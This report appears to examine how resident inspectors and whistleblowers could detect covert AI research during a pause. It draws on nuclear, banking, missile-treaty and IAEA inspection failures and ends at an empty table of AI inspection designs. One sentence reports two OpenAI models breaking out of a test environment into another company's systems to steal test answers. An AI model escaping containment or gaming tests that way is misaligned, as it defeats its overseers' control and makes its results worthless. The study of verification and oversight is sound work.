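# Resident inspectors and whistleblowers as ways to detect secret AI research during a pause

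## What would a research pause forbid, and who might break it in secret?

A research pause is a binding order or agreement to stop specified kinds of artificial intelligence research, especially research that AI systems do to improve AI, while other work continues. Its supporters fear that companies will build systems they cannot control before anyone knows how to make them safe. A government that ordered a pause would need to know whether companies and other governments had really stopped. Counting computer chips and monitoring data centres can provide part of the answer. Resident inspectors and whistleblowers could also help. Resident inspectors are officials who work full time at the inspected site and have a legal right of access, and whistleblowers are insiders who report wrongdoing to someone able to act on it. How much either could detect depends on exactly what the pause forbids.

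### How AI models improve

An AI model like the ones behind ChatGPT is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input, such as a question, into an output. During training, a computer runs the model on many examples and adjusts the weights a little each time to bring its output closer to what the developers want. The first and longest stage, pre-training, usually has the model predict the next fragment of text across a huge amount of writing and code. Post-training then adjusts the model further, for instance by rewarding correct solutions to problems. Running the finished model to answer requests is called inference.

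*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) attributes AI progress to computing power, algorithms and data. Computing power is the number of arithmetic operations that specialised chips, such as Nvidia's H100, perform during training. Algorithms are the methods for training and running a model, and data is what the model learns from. A company can get a better model by using more computing power with the same algorithms or by finding better algorithms, so a government that limits only chips leaves research on algorithms unrestricted.

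Proposals for a long pause cover capabilities research (work meant to make AI systems more able or cheaper to build) as well as giant training runs, because this research reduces the computing needed to train a capable model. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of ability fall about threefold every year. At that rate, a model that takes 1,000 chips to train today would take about a dozen in four years. A single advance can also cut the requirement sharply. By the same estimate, the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut it about sevenfold.

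Inside a company, much of this research looks like ordinary computer work. Someone has an idea, writes some code, tries it on a small model, and moves to a bigger one if the idea seems to help. The early tests can need little computing power. Scher cites a finding that about half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less than eight H100 chips' worth of computing capacity to develop. But many ideas that work on a small model fail on a large one, and testing them on large models takes far more chips, which makes the later work easier to notice.

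AI agents can now do some AI research. An agent is a model that uses tools to carry out a task of many steps on its own. In research, it can read the existing code, write a change, run the experiment, examine the result and try again. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", as Axios reported in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. People who want a pause usually fear recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over the design and training of their successors and each generation builds the next faster than people could. The more immediate problem for anyone enforcing a pause is that a company could send all its researchers home while its agents continued the research.

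### What would stop and what would carry on

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours halting the development of superintelligence, have drafted a full agreement for a coalition led by the United States and China. The agreement would prohibit training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, which is less than it took to train DeepSeek-R1, a leading Chinese model of early 2025. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring, while smaller runs would need neither.

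The draft's research rules cover improvements to the training of general-purpose AI that would make systems much more capable or much cheaper to build, training methods that would work outside monitored facilities, and better AI chips. An international technical body would sort all such research into two classes. Nobody may do *banned research*, and governments must also keep people from funding, hosting, teaching or publishing it. *Controlled research* may continue if the national government monitors it and opens it to the technical body's review. Scher and colleagues call both classes "restricted research". Scher's 2026 paper uses the term only for banned research, and that narrower meaning is the useful one for questions about cheating.

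A pause would still allow much AI work. Companies could keep running their existing models, including ChatGPT. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, climate modelling or medical diagnosis, would stay legal as long as it did not advance general abilities. Safety research would presumably continue too, since Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the halt only once researchers have a years-long record of solving problems in alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers intend.

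During a pause, a company like OpenAI or Anthropic would still have its engineers, chips and models, and some of its lawful daily work would look a lot like the work the agreement forbids. The draft's wording shows how hard it is to draw the line between them. It restricts research that would "significantly" increase capabilities or "materially" advance toward superintelligence, and the technical body may move the boundary as conditions change. Scher's later paper on verification leaves open where the line falls. That is reasonable for a survey of methods, but nobody can say how well an inspector would spot forbidden research until someone defines it.

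The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in the US House of Representatives, would create a much narrower power. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a company's development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model after finding that the model poses an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act*. The bill's text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model helps someone make a weapon, commits a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control.

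The Secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination, and it would expire after 45 days. A final order would need a written finding and would last 90 days, and each renewal would need a new finding. The company could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Each violation would carry a fine of up to $10 million a day, or at most $900 million over a full 90-day order, and wilful violations would be crimes. The bill's top tier covers developers that spend at least $10 billion on AI development over three years, so the threat of prosecution may well deter those companies more than the fine.

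An order under the bill would apply to a specific model and a danger that officials can already describe. The bill defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times the limit in the draft agreement, so a team testing a new training method on small models would probably not be covered. The Secretary could still restrict some research, because the bill covers "internal use" and so would allow an order forbidding a company to run its best model as a research agent.

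### Where the law stands in December 2026

No mandatory research pause is in force. The FRONTIER Act is still a bill. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that it was introduced on 23 July and referred to two House committees the same day. In September, cosponsor Suhas Subramanyam pressed for a committee vote (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). In early November, *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) still described the bill as proposed. It also reported a rival draft from Anthropic, under which the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court to block a dangerous model. Any bill that Congress has not passed by early January lapses and must be reintroduced. Democrats will then hold both chambers, but what they will do about AI is still unclear (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech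 Policy Roundup*).

The closest things to a research pause so far have been narrower or voluntary. In the summer, the US government used export controls to make Anthropic suspend two models for several weeks, which kept customers from using them but did not restrict research. On 25 September, OpenAI chose to pause training of its most capable models, a decision it could reverse on its own.

### Why the question became practical

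On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, to steal the answers to the test they were taking.

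The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to build the means of slowing automated AI development if that becomes necessary, but they did not ask for a pause. They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", as reproduced by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. They also said that companies and countries don't slow down on their own because their competitors might not.

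"We can't pause," US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September, because "the Chinese won't pause". This is a serious objection to a pause by one country, and Scher and colleagues partly concede it, estimating in 2025 that a Chinese company might catch up around six months after an American halt. The objection is weaker against a pause that both countries can check, because each could stop on condition that the other did, and start again on evidence of cheating. Whether Bessent is right about a joint pause therefore depends a good deal on whether anyone would discover a secret project in time.

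Companies within one country face the same problem. In September, Amodei called on the industry to slow down, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said he would match Anthropic's commitment. Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis endorsed the idea but made no similar commitments, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

### Who might carry on

A covert project is restricted research hidden from the authorities, either in a laboratory they know about or at a secret site. Scher considers three kinds of violator: states, established AI organisations, and rogue academics or other researchers with few resources. Splitting the established organisations further is useful because cheating ordered by a company's leaders leaves different traces from cheating by a single team.

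A state has the most resources for breaking a pause in secret. It can sign the agreement in public and run what Scher compares to a secret Manhattan Project, with its own data centres, good security, and police who don't want to investigate. Inspectors would not know where to go. But even a state needs people with the right skills, and there are few of them. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, with perhaps only hundreds of people critical to frontier work. If a number of them left their usual jobs at once, other governments might well notice.

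If the leaders of a known AI company secretly continued banned research, the authorities would already have the company's address, its staff list and a record of its chips. Scher regards such companies as generally law-abiding and expects a criminal ban to change behaviour a great deal. His informal guess, which he calls speculative, is that worldwide effort on frontier research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. Leaders who defied the ban would need enough employees willing to do the work and keep quiet about it.

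A team can also break the rules without any decision by senior leaders. Its approved project might be controlled research, safety work or the upkeep of an existing product, and the team may keep describing its work that way after the work has changed. Some members may sincerely think the work is allowed. Nearby colleagues may see nothing to report, so detection depends on someone who can judge the research itself. Scher and colleagues seem to have expected this, since their draft would place auditors in organisations whose projects are hard to tell apart from forbidden ones.

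The last possible violator is a small independent group, perhaps a few academics who think the ban is wrong. Scher expects that such a group, if it makes any progress, will do so slowly or through a new approach to AI. Its main limit is computing power. The draft agreement would allow at most 16 H100 chips (about $500,000 in 2025) outside monitored facilities, and a training run of 10²⁴ operations on that many chips would take about two years. The larger worry is that the group discovers a method and someone with more chips uses it. A group of five also has few members who might report it.

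### Checking a known site and finding an unknown one

The authorities face two different tasks in these cases. At a declared organisation, meaning one that they know about and that has accepted monitoring, they have to decide whether the work is permitted, which takes access, time and technical judgement. For undeclared sites, they do not know whether there is anything to find, so they need a lead before an inspector can help. Nuclear inspection is divided in the same way. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors the material that states declare, and under a 1997 protocol it also gained wider access to look for undeclared material.

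Scher sorts his 28 candidate methods partly by whether they apply to covert projects or declared organisations, and ranks them by informally weighing their benefits and drawbacks. Whistleblowers rank first among the eight methods for covert projects. Full-time human auditors rank second among the twelve for declared organisations, behind the use of AI to review a company's code. The ranking is one researcher's judgement, and nobody has yet tried most of these methods on AI research.

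A resident inspector's clean report covers only the site where the inspector works, not a building across town or in another country. A whistleblower can reveal that other building, but only if someone who knows about it decides to talk, and somebody still has to go in afterwards to establish what the work is. For example, a company might follow the rules at its declared laboratory and run a second project elsewhere. The inspector at the laboratory might notice that some of the best engineers are often absent, but the authorities would probably learn where they go only if one of them talked.

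## What have resident inspectors caught and missed in nuclear plants, banks and missile factories?

American nuclear plants have had resident government inspectors since the 1970s, the largest American banks host teams of government examiners, and from 1988 to 2001 Washington and Moscow posted inspectors at the gates of each other's missile factories. In the best-documented failures at plants and banks, the inspectors had access to important evidence but either didn't understand it or didn't act on it. In Iraq before 1991, by contrast, international inspectors regularly visited the right site but had no routine right to enter the buildings that mattered.

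### Two inspectors at every nuclear plant

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects America's nuclear plants. Its inspectors at first travelled from regional offices. A two-year trial began in June 1974 with two inspectors, based at or near the plants, who covered four reactor sites between them, according to *Placing Resident Inspectors at Nuclear Powerplant Sites* (1979), a study by Congress's audit agency, the GAO. The NRC adopted resident inspection in 1977 and posted its first 20 residents in 1978. It sped up the postings after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979, and by 1981 every operating plant site had a resident, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders*.

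The NRC's current policy, in *Light-Water Reactor Inspection Program* (2026), is to post two resident inspectors to a site with one or two reactors and three to a site with three. In late 2022 the NRC had about 150 residents, including some at fuel factories and construction sites. They read the control room's logbooks, watch tests and repairs, walk round the plant, and check that the company has fixed the problems it has recorded. Workers can also bring safety complaints to them on site.

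The NRC's regulations require the company to give inspectors an office with full access to the plant and enough privacy that nobody can see or overhear what goes on inside. They also bar the company from warning its staff that an inspector has arrived, unless the inspector asks it to. A resident or a qualified stand-in should be on site on weekdays, with no gap of more than three working days. Each site must also get at least 50 hours of inspection a year during nights, weekends or holidays, on days the company can't predict. But the NRC acknowledges that its inspectors check only small samples of what a plant does, which they choose by risk.

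According to a later NRC account, Congress worried in 1980 that under this arrangement one resident might not know enough to oversee everything that happens at a nuclear plant, and that frequent contact with the staff might make residents less objective. When inspectors drift towards the interests and outlook of those they inspect, it is usually called capture.

The NRC has made more visible efforts to prevent capture. Early on, it regarded a second resident as the best protection, since each would have a colleague who didn't work for the company. It discourages residents from socialising with plant employees and makes them disclose any earlier relationships. Under the NRC's *Oversight and Objectivity of Inspectors and Examiners at Licensee Facilities*, residents spend at least a week a year inspecting another site. Managers watch each inspector at work once a year where practicable, and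 assess the inspector's objectivity in the annual review. The NRC also doesn't want inspectors to be hostile to the company, so managers ask plant executives for feedback. This can expose a bullying inspector, but it also lets a company complain about a strict one.

Residents can also stay at one plant for only a limited time. The limit was seven years in June 2025 (NRC, 2025) and has been ten since July 2026. The NRC (2026) made the same change for residents at fuel factories.

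Most of what resident inspectors catch is unspectacular, because a problem found early tends to end as a paragraph in a quarterly report. *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (King, 2026), a proposal from the NRC's staff to its commissioners, has the best figures. The staff reviewed ten years of findings about how well plants identify and correct their own problems. Of the 972 findings, 12 reached "white", the grade for low to moderate safety significance. None of those 12 came from the large team inspection that visited each plant every two years. The staff concluded that residents and regional inspectors were more likely to find significant problems in their daily work and when following up particular issues. This is decent evidence for steady presence over occasional large visits, although the figures don't separate what residents found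 from what regional inspectors found.

### Davis-Besse: the residents saw the rust

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio were repairing a cracked nozzle in the lid of the reactor vessel when the nozzle tipped to one side. Beside it they found a hole the size of a pineapple. The coolant in this type of reactor is water containing boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction, and leaking coolant had eaten through more than six inches of carbon steel. The NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* explained later that year that only a thin stainless-steel lining was still holding the coolant in, and that the lining wasn't designed to do that.

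An NRC inspection team concluded that corrosion of the reactor lid at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant had gone undetected for at least four years, even though NRC resident inspectors had worked there throughout. The agency later estimated, with many caveats, that the plant could have run for another 2 to 13 months before the lid failed.

The residents had seen many symptoms, which GAO listed in a May 2004 report. Unexplained coolant leakage rose from about 0.06 gallons a minute to as much as 0.8 in 1998. After a repair in 1999, it settled at roughly three times the old level, still well under the legal limit of one gallon a minute. So much boric acid drifted through the building that the plant's owner, FirstEnergy, cleaned the air coolers 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001, which it had seldom needed to do before. Filters on the radiation monitors, which normally lasted a month, clogged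 hundreds of times and contained rust. In 1999 NRC inspectors described the rust and leakage as a "distraction to plant personnel".

Then, according to a FirstEnergy official, the official showed one of the two residents a report with photographs of rust-coloured acid on the reactor lid during a refuelling shutdown in 2000. The resident told GAO that he didn't remember the photographs and that they wouldn't have worried him at the time, because he didn't know what rust and boric acid on the lid could mean. The other resident thought he had quite possibly read the report and assumed that FirstEnergy would clean the lid before restarting the reactor. FirstEnergy's paperwork indicated that it had cleaned the lid, but it had not finished cleaning it.

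GAO blamed three connected failings in the inspections. The residents did not know that these symptoms could mean the lid was corroding. They thought they already understood the cause, because the company was visibly dealing with it, so they did not fully pass the information on. Since nobody grasped how serious the problem was, the NRC sent no extra inspectors. The NRC also considered FirstEnergy a good performer, which made the company's explanations easier to accept.

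Some people at the NRC did have the missing knowledge. Tests had indicated that boric acid solutions from a leaking nozzle could eat away about four inches of steel a year, at leak rates too small for the plant's instruments to measure directly. According to the NRC's task force, few of its staff knew about those results. The task force called the damage preventable and blamed the NRC, the plant and the wider industry for failing to learn from earlier leaks. Senior managers endorsed 49 of its 51 recommendations.

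The NRC's inspector general recorded in 2004 that the agency had acknowledged an "institutional failure" during the 2000 shutdown. The NRC (2004) objected that GAO's draft gave an unbalanced picture of its actions, but the disagreement was about how harshly to judge the agency as a whole. Nobody disputed that resident inspectors had seen signs of the leak and failed to recognize what they meant.

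In 2006 FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary agreed to pay $28 million and acknowledged that prosecutors could prove its employees had knowingly misled the NRC about the condition of the lid. This made the residents' ignorance matter more, because an inspector who doesn't know what a symptom means has to rely on the operator's explanation, and here that explanation was false.

Inspectors' limited technical breadth explains more of what went wrong at Davis-Besse than capture does. Congress had raised both worries in 1980. The breadth problem is harder in AI research, because rust on a reactor lid is visible to anyone who looks, while a forbidden experiment may be a few changed lines in a large body of permitted code.

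### What the NRC cut in 2026

On 25 March 2026 the NRC's commissioners voted to reduce the "baseline" inspections that every plant receives. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* gives the reduction in hours as 38%, including changes from 2025 and separate proposals on security. In King's version, annual inspection hours at a site fall from 2,018 to 1,245. Inspections of emergency preparedness are cut the most, by 56%.

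Every operating plant keeps at least two residents, but their work changes. King proposed to abolish five of the procedures that residents normally carry out and move their important parts into other procedures, which would save a net 232 hours a year. Residents would spend some of that time helping with engineering, emergency and security inspections that regional specialists used to handle, and the rest filling in wherever a site needed extra people.

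The commissioners approved most of this and cut engineering inspections further. King had suggested a smaller engineering inspection each year, but they made it once every three years, according to a law firm's account, Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process*. They kept the team inspection of how plants fix their own problems, which King wanted to fold into the residents' work, but halved the team to two people and changed the inspection from every two years to every three.

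So the residents will have fewer specialists to turn to. In 1979, GAO advised that residents should complement the regional inspectors, not replace them. Davis-Besse illustrates why, since the residents there needed someone who knew about corrosion. King's proposal also reduces the hours for reviewing boric acid corrosion, based on survey data and the industry's performance.

A less noticed change, which may matter more, is that inspectors will now formally record a problem only if it has had some actual impact, such as putting a safety system out of action. A loss of safety margin that leaves the equipment working will usually count as minor. The company must still correct minor problems, but inspectors mostly leave them out of their reports, and the NRC instructs inspectors not to track or chart them. The leak at Davis-Besse was always below the legal limit, and GAO found that it no longer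 appeared in inspection reports after a 2000 reform restricted them to problems of more than minor significance. The sign-off sheet for King's proposal records one refusal to concur, from the NRC's Region III, which oversees Davis-Besse. Region III's objection concerned the threshold for recording problems, and the NRC has not published the objection.

The case for the cuts is that plants have become safer. King reports that events which could have led to serious accidents have fallen by about 60% over 25 years, and emergency shutdowns by about half. Plants may now need less inspection, but inspection may also have contributed to the improvement, and the NRC has no uninspected plants for comparison. King concedes that nobody can calculate exactly how many inspection hours are enough and that, among other drawbacks, the cuts may cause inspectors to miss hidden defects or notice early signs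 of decline later.

Before the vote, an NRC staff member told Nilsen, for the CNN story *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has*, that inspectors had found significant safety problems that the plants had missed. The staff member did not expect the cuts to cause a major accident, but thought inspectors would overlook things. Allison Macfarlane, a former NRC chair, was more worried about the White House's new power to review the agency's safety rules, and said the United States no longer has an independent nuclear regulator. A research pause would also depend on inspectors, and a later government that found them burdensome could cut their hours without repealing the pause.

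### Bank examiners and the London Whale

Two federal agencies do most of the examining at America's largest banks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), part of the Treasury, supervises nationally chartered banks. The Federal Reserve, the central bank, supervises the companies that own them, as well as some banks directly. Examiners can see any of a bank's records and question its officers under oath.

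Big banks have far more resident inspectors than nuclear plants do. In May 2012 the *New York Times* reported that about 70 staff from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and 40 from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York worked inside JPMorgan Chase. But the bank had around 260,000 employees, and none of the examiners were stationed in its Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's spare deposits.

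That year the office lost at least $6.2 billion on complicated bets on whether companies would repay their debts. Other traders called the man who placed them the "London Whale" because his positions were so large. A Senate subcommittee's March 2013 report, *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades*, found that the portfolio had tripled in the first three months of 2012, to $157 billion measured by the debts it covered. The office had exceeded its risk limits more than 330 times in four months. JPMorgan left data on the portfolio out of its routine reports to the OCC and answered questions with bland assurances. The OCC did not follow up on the breaches that the bank reported, and started asking hard questions only after the press wrote about the trades in April.

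The Federal Reserve's inspector general found in 2014 that New York Fed examiners had spotted risks in the Chief Investment Office years before the losses. They planned examinations of it for 2008 and 2010, but never carried them out or told the OCC about their concerns. The inspector general did not claim that the examinations would have prevented the losses. The case is about as close as banking gets to a covert project by one team inside a known company. More than a hundred officials were in the building with almost unlimited legal access, but the unit escaped close attention because it described its work as routine management of the bank's own money.

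### Deference and delay

Bank examiners have a reputation for deferring to banks, and some of the evidence comes from the New York Fed itself. After the 2008 financial crisis, its president, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to find out what had gone wrong. Beim's 2009 *Report on Systemic Risk and Bank Supervision* drew on confidential interviews with staff. They said that examiners were afraid to contradict their bosses and that the search for consensus watered down their conclusions. Beim also reported that examiners deferred too much to the banks. One interviewee said they had seen regulatory capture set in within three weeks of starting the job.

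A dispute a few years later suggested the culture had not changed much. The New York Fed hired Carmen Segarra, a lawyer, in October 2011 and placed her at Goldman Sachs. She concluded that Goldman had no adequate firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest. By her account, her superiors pressed her to change that finding and fired her in May 2012 because she wouldn't. The New York Fed denied this and said it fired her for her performance. A judge dismissed her lawsuit in 2014 without a trial.

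Segarra had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings, and ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* published extracts that September. In one, a senior Fed official describes a Goldman deal as legal but shady, and his team then raises it with the bank very gently. The recordings don't establish why Segarra lost her job, but they fit what Beim's interviewees had described. She made them when the New York Fed had already had his report for two years.

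Examiners found the problems at Silicon Valley Bank but acted too late. The bank failed on 10 March 2023, after depositors withdrew more than $40 billion in a day. Seven weeks later, a review by Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's head of supervision, reported that the bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. In summer 2022 examiners had lowered their rating of its management and begun drafting a formal agreement to make the bank improve, but they had not finished it when the bank failed.

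Barr blamed the bank's managers first, but he also criticized his own institution. Supervisors had not fully appreciated how vulnerable the bank had become as it grew, and when they found weaknesses, they did not make the bank fix them quickly enough. Staff told the reviewers that they had felt pressure to gather more evidence before acting. During a research pause, an inspector might suspect a forbidden project in March and spend until October building a case, and the company could have finished the work by then.

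### Does closer supervision reduce risk?

Cases like these are a biased sample, because disasters that examiners prevent don't make the news. Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser, economists at the New York Fed, avoided this bias in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (2020). The Federal Reserve divides the country into 12 districts, and records of examiners' working hours show that the largest banks in each district get extra attention. A medium-sized bank may therefore get much more attention in a district of small banks than it would in New York. The economists matched banks that were among the largest in their district with similar banks elsewhere that were not, so the main difference within each pair was how closely examiners watched them.

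The more closely watched banks held less risky loans, had less volatile results and suffered less in industry downturns, but they did not grow more slowly or make lower profits. This is the best evidence here that inspectors change behaviour as well as record it. However, the study compares more supervision with less, rather than some supervision with none. It also measures ordinary prudence, and a bank making slightly safer loans because examiners are around faces a different decision from a company considering whether to hide a banned project.

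American bank supervision has since moved in the other direction. In October 2025 Michelle Bowman, Barr's successor, announced plans to cut the staff of the Federal Reserve Board's supervision division by about 30% by the end of 2026. Under new operating principles, examiners are to concentrate on material financial risks and spend less effort on a bank's processes and paperwork. The OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation proposed similar limits on when examiners may issue formal criticisms. From January 2026 the OCC also dropped its fixed list of examination tasks for community banks.

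Supporters say that examiners had overwhelmed banks with minor complaints and missed the large dangers, and Silicon Valley Bank's 31 open findings partly support this. Barr, who remained on the Fed's board, warned that the changes would weaken supervision. The supporters' reasoning resembles the NRC's and carries a similar risk. A threshold of material harm works well when inspectors can tell early which problems are material, which the residents at Davis-Besse could not do.

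### Inspectors at the factory gate

The inspectors at missile factories had a narrower job. In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and to make no more. A factory at Votkinsk, about 1,000 kilometres east of Moscow, made compliance hard to verify. It had assembled the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and was still assembling the longer-range SS-25, which the treaty allowed. The first stages of the two missiles looked much the same from outside.

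Each side could keep up to 30 inspectors at one of the other's plants for as long as 13 years. The Americans went to Votkinsk in July 1988, and Soviet inspectors went to a plant in Magna, Utah, that had made rocket motors for the banned Pershing II. The inspectors could not enter the production buildings. They watched the gates, patrolled the perimeter, and could measure and check any vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile. The Americans could look inside a missile's canister eight times a year. From 1990 they could also use an X-ray machine, CargoScan, to image the second stage, where the two missiles differed.

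The American inspectors never reported an SS-20 leaving Votkinsk. They may have deterred cheating, or the Soviets may not have wanted to cheat there, and the record doesn't show which. The one serious dispute came in March 1990, when the Soviets objected to how CargoScan worked and sent out three missiles without letting the Americans scan them. The inspectors reported this immediately, and the governments then settled the dispute. Resident inspectors can be useful even when they are denied access, because they can report the refusal as a warning.

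Monitoring the gate at Votkinsk gave Washington no information about other places. In 1990 East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria revealed that they held SS-23 missiles, another banned type, which Moscow had supplied without telling the Americans. Washington learned about them because those countries' governments had changed, not from any resident inspector.

### Iraq's programme next door to the inspectors

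The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had no resident inspectors in Iraq. Its inspectors visited Tuwaitha, the main nuclear research centre near Baghdad, about twice a year and counted the declared reactor fuel to check that none had gone into weapons. They found it all present, including in November 1990, after Iraq had invaded Kuwait.

Iraq was meanwhile trying to build a bomb. Scientists at Tuwaitha worked on enriching uranium in buildings that the inspectors did not enter, and secretly separated a small amount of plutonium. Iraq was also building larger enrichment plants elsewhere. After invading Kuwait, it began a crash programme to make a weapon from the fuel that the IAEA was counting. The inspectors' reports were accurate about the fuel but did not reveal the weapons work.

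The secret came out after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991 and the UN Security Council gave inspectors much stronger powers. An Iraqi engineer who had defected described the enrichment work. That June inspectors photographed trucks hurrying away with the equipment while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots, and in September a team seized documents on weapon design and then spent four days stuck in a Baghdad car park because it refused to give them back. (Iraq's biological weapons programme took the inspectors longer to expose.)

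The IAEA's mistake before the war was partly due to limits on its legal powers. Inspectors normally went to agreed points in declared facilities and checked declared material. The agency could ask for a special inspection elsewhere, but it had little information about where to look. The 1997 protocol later widened its access, and the agency now gathers much more information. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes how the agency's analysts compare what a state declares with what inspectors find and with outside material, including news reports, scientific papers and tips from other governments. A database collects new public material twice a day, and an analyst responsible for the country checks it by hand.

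### A safety inspector and a treaty inspector want different things

An NRC resident inspector can usually assume that the company also wants to avoid a meltdown. Most of the job is helping the operator notice what it has overlooked, and it makes sense to leave minor repairs to the company. The American inspectors at Votkinsk couldn't assume that the Soviets shared their goal, so they wanted to measure the missile themselves rather than rely on what the Soviets said it was. Bank examiners are in between, since a bank wants to survive but its traders may want to hide a loss until it recovers.

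Companies can also stop cooperating without warning. FirstEnergy's staff misled the NRC and JPMorgan withheld data from the OCC, and in both cases officials used to cooperation were slow to adjust. During a research pause, an inspector might face an honest company with one dishonest team, or a company whose leaders were running the covert project. A trusting relationship with the company would help in the first case, because the team's colleagues would be more willing to talk, but it could be a serious weakness in the second.

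The treaty inspectors could also look for physical evidence, an advantage that AI inspectors would lack. A missile stage is several metres long and has to leave by the gate, uranium can be weighed, and a corroding reactor lid sheds rust. Banks are the closer comparison for AI research, because a bank's risk exists mainly in records and in the judgement of the people who read them. Banks are also where inspectors have had the most trouble, despite their large numbers, good qualifications and full legal access.

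### Do remedies for capture work?

Rotating inspectors is the most common remedy, and some evidence from outside nuclear plants and banks supports it. Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill studied nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions in factories around the world for *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (2016). Audit teams reported fewer violations when a member had inspected the factory before. The factories may have improved by the later visits, though the researchers tried to account for such differences. Better-trained teams reported more violations.

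Another remedy is to send someone from a different organisation. State and federal examiners take turns inspecting many American state-chartered banks on a fixed timetable. *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), by Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi, compared how the two judged the same banks and found that federal examiners lowered ratings almost twice as often. Banks with more lenient state regulators were more likely to fail. The paper found no sign that state examiners were being lenient to get jobs at the banks. Concern for the local economy and differences in resources explained more of the gap. A national government that inspects its own leading AI companies may be under similar economic pressure, which is an argument for including some foreign inspectors under an international pause.

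The strongest evidence is about who chooses and pays the inspector. In Gujarat, India, industrial plants used to hire their own pollution auditors, who routinely reported emissions just under the legal limit. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013) describes a two-year experiment that Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran with the state regulator. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the regulator assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants then cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so the results don't show how much each contributed. A judgement about whether an experiment counts as forbidden research would also be harder to check than an emissions reading, which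 has a right answer.

American law also tries to stop examiners from favoring banks that might later hire them. Since 2005, senior examiners who leave the government have had to wait a year before working for a bank they recently supervised. The same temptation would be strong in AI, where a company can offer a good inspector many times a government salary.

Inspectorates lose knowledge when they move their staff. The New York Fed reorganised its supervisors in 2011, a few months before the portfolio of JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office tripled. The Fed's inspector general found that the team at JPMorgan lost much of its knowledge of that office in the reorganisation. A resident who has spent six years in one place is more likely to be friendly with the staff, but also more likely to notice that something has changed. The NRC's new ten-year limit favours keeping that experience. The NRC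 may also have chosen it because the posts are hard to fill, since seven resident offices fell below 90% of their planned staffing in 2025.

Shorter postings than the NRC's would probably be better on balance for AI inspectors, because AI methods change so quickly that an inspector's technical knowledge would be out of date long before ten years were up. Overlapping postings would limit the loss of site knowledge when inspectors change. The NRC already allows a new resident to start up to 12 months before the old one leaves, so the newcomer has time to learn how the site normally runs.

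## How would inspectors work inside an AI company?

No government has yet put inspectors inside an AI company to enforce a research pause, but four proposals are detailed enough to compare. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) sets out whole-lab inspection, in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside both countries' leading AI companies and could read almost everything there. Scher includes full-time auditors in his catalogue of 28 methods, but would leave most of the reading to software. In a September 2026 essay, the AI policy writer Anton Leicht argues for sending in people from independent research organisations instead of officials. The FRONTIER Act would make the largest developers hire government-licensed private bodies called independent verification organisations (IVOs).

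Only the first two designs are meant to check that research has stopped. The other two are for overseeing safety in general, but a government could ask the same people to check on a pause.

| Design | Who employs the inspectors | What they may see | What they may order | Whom they tell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
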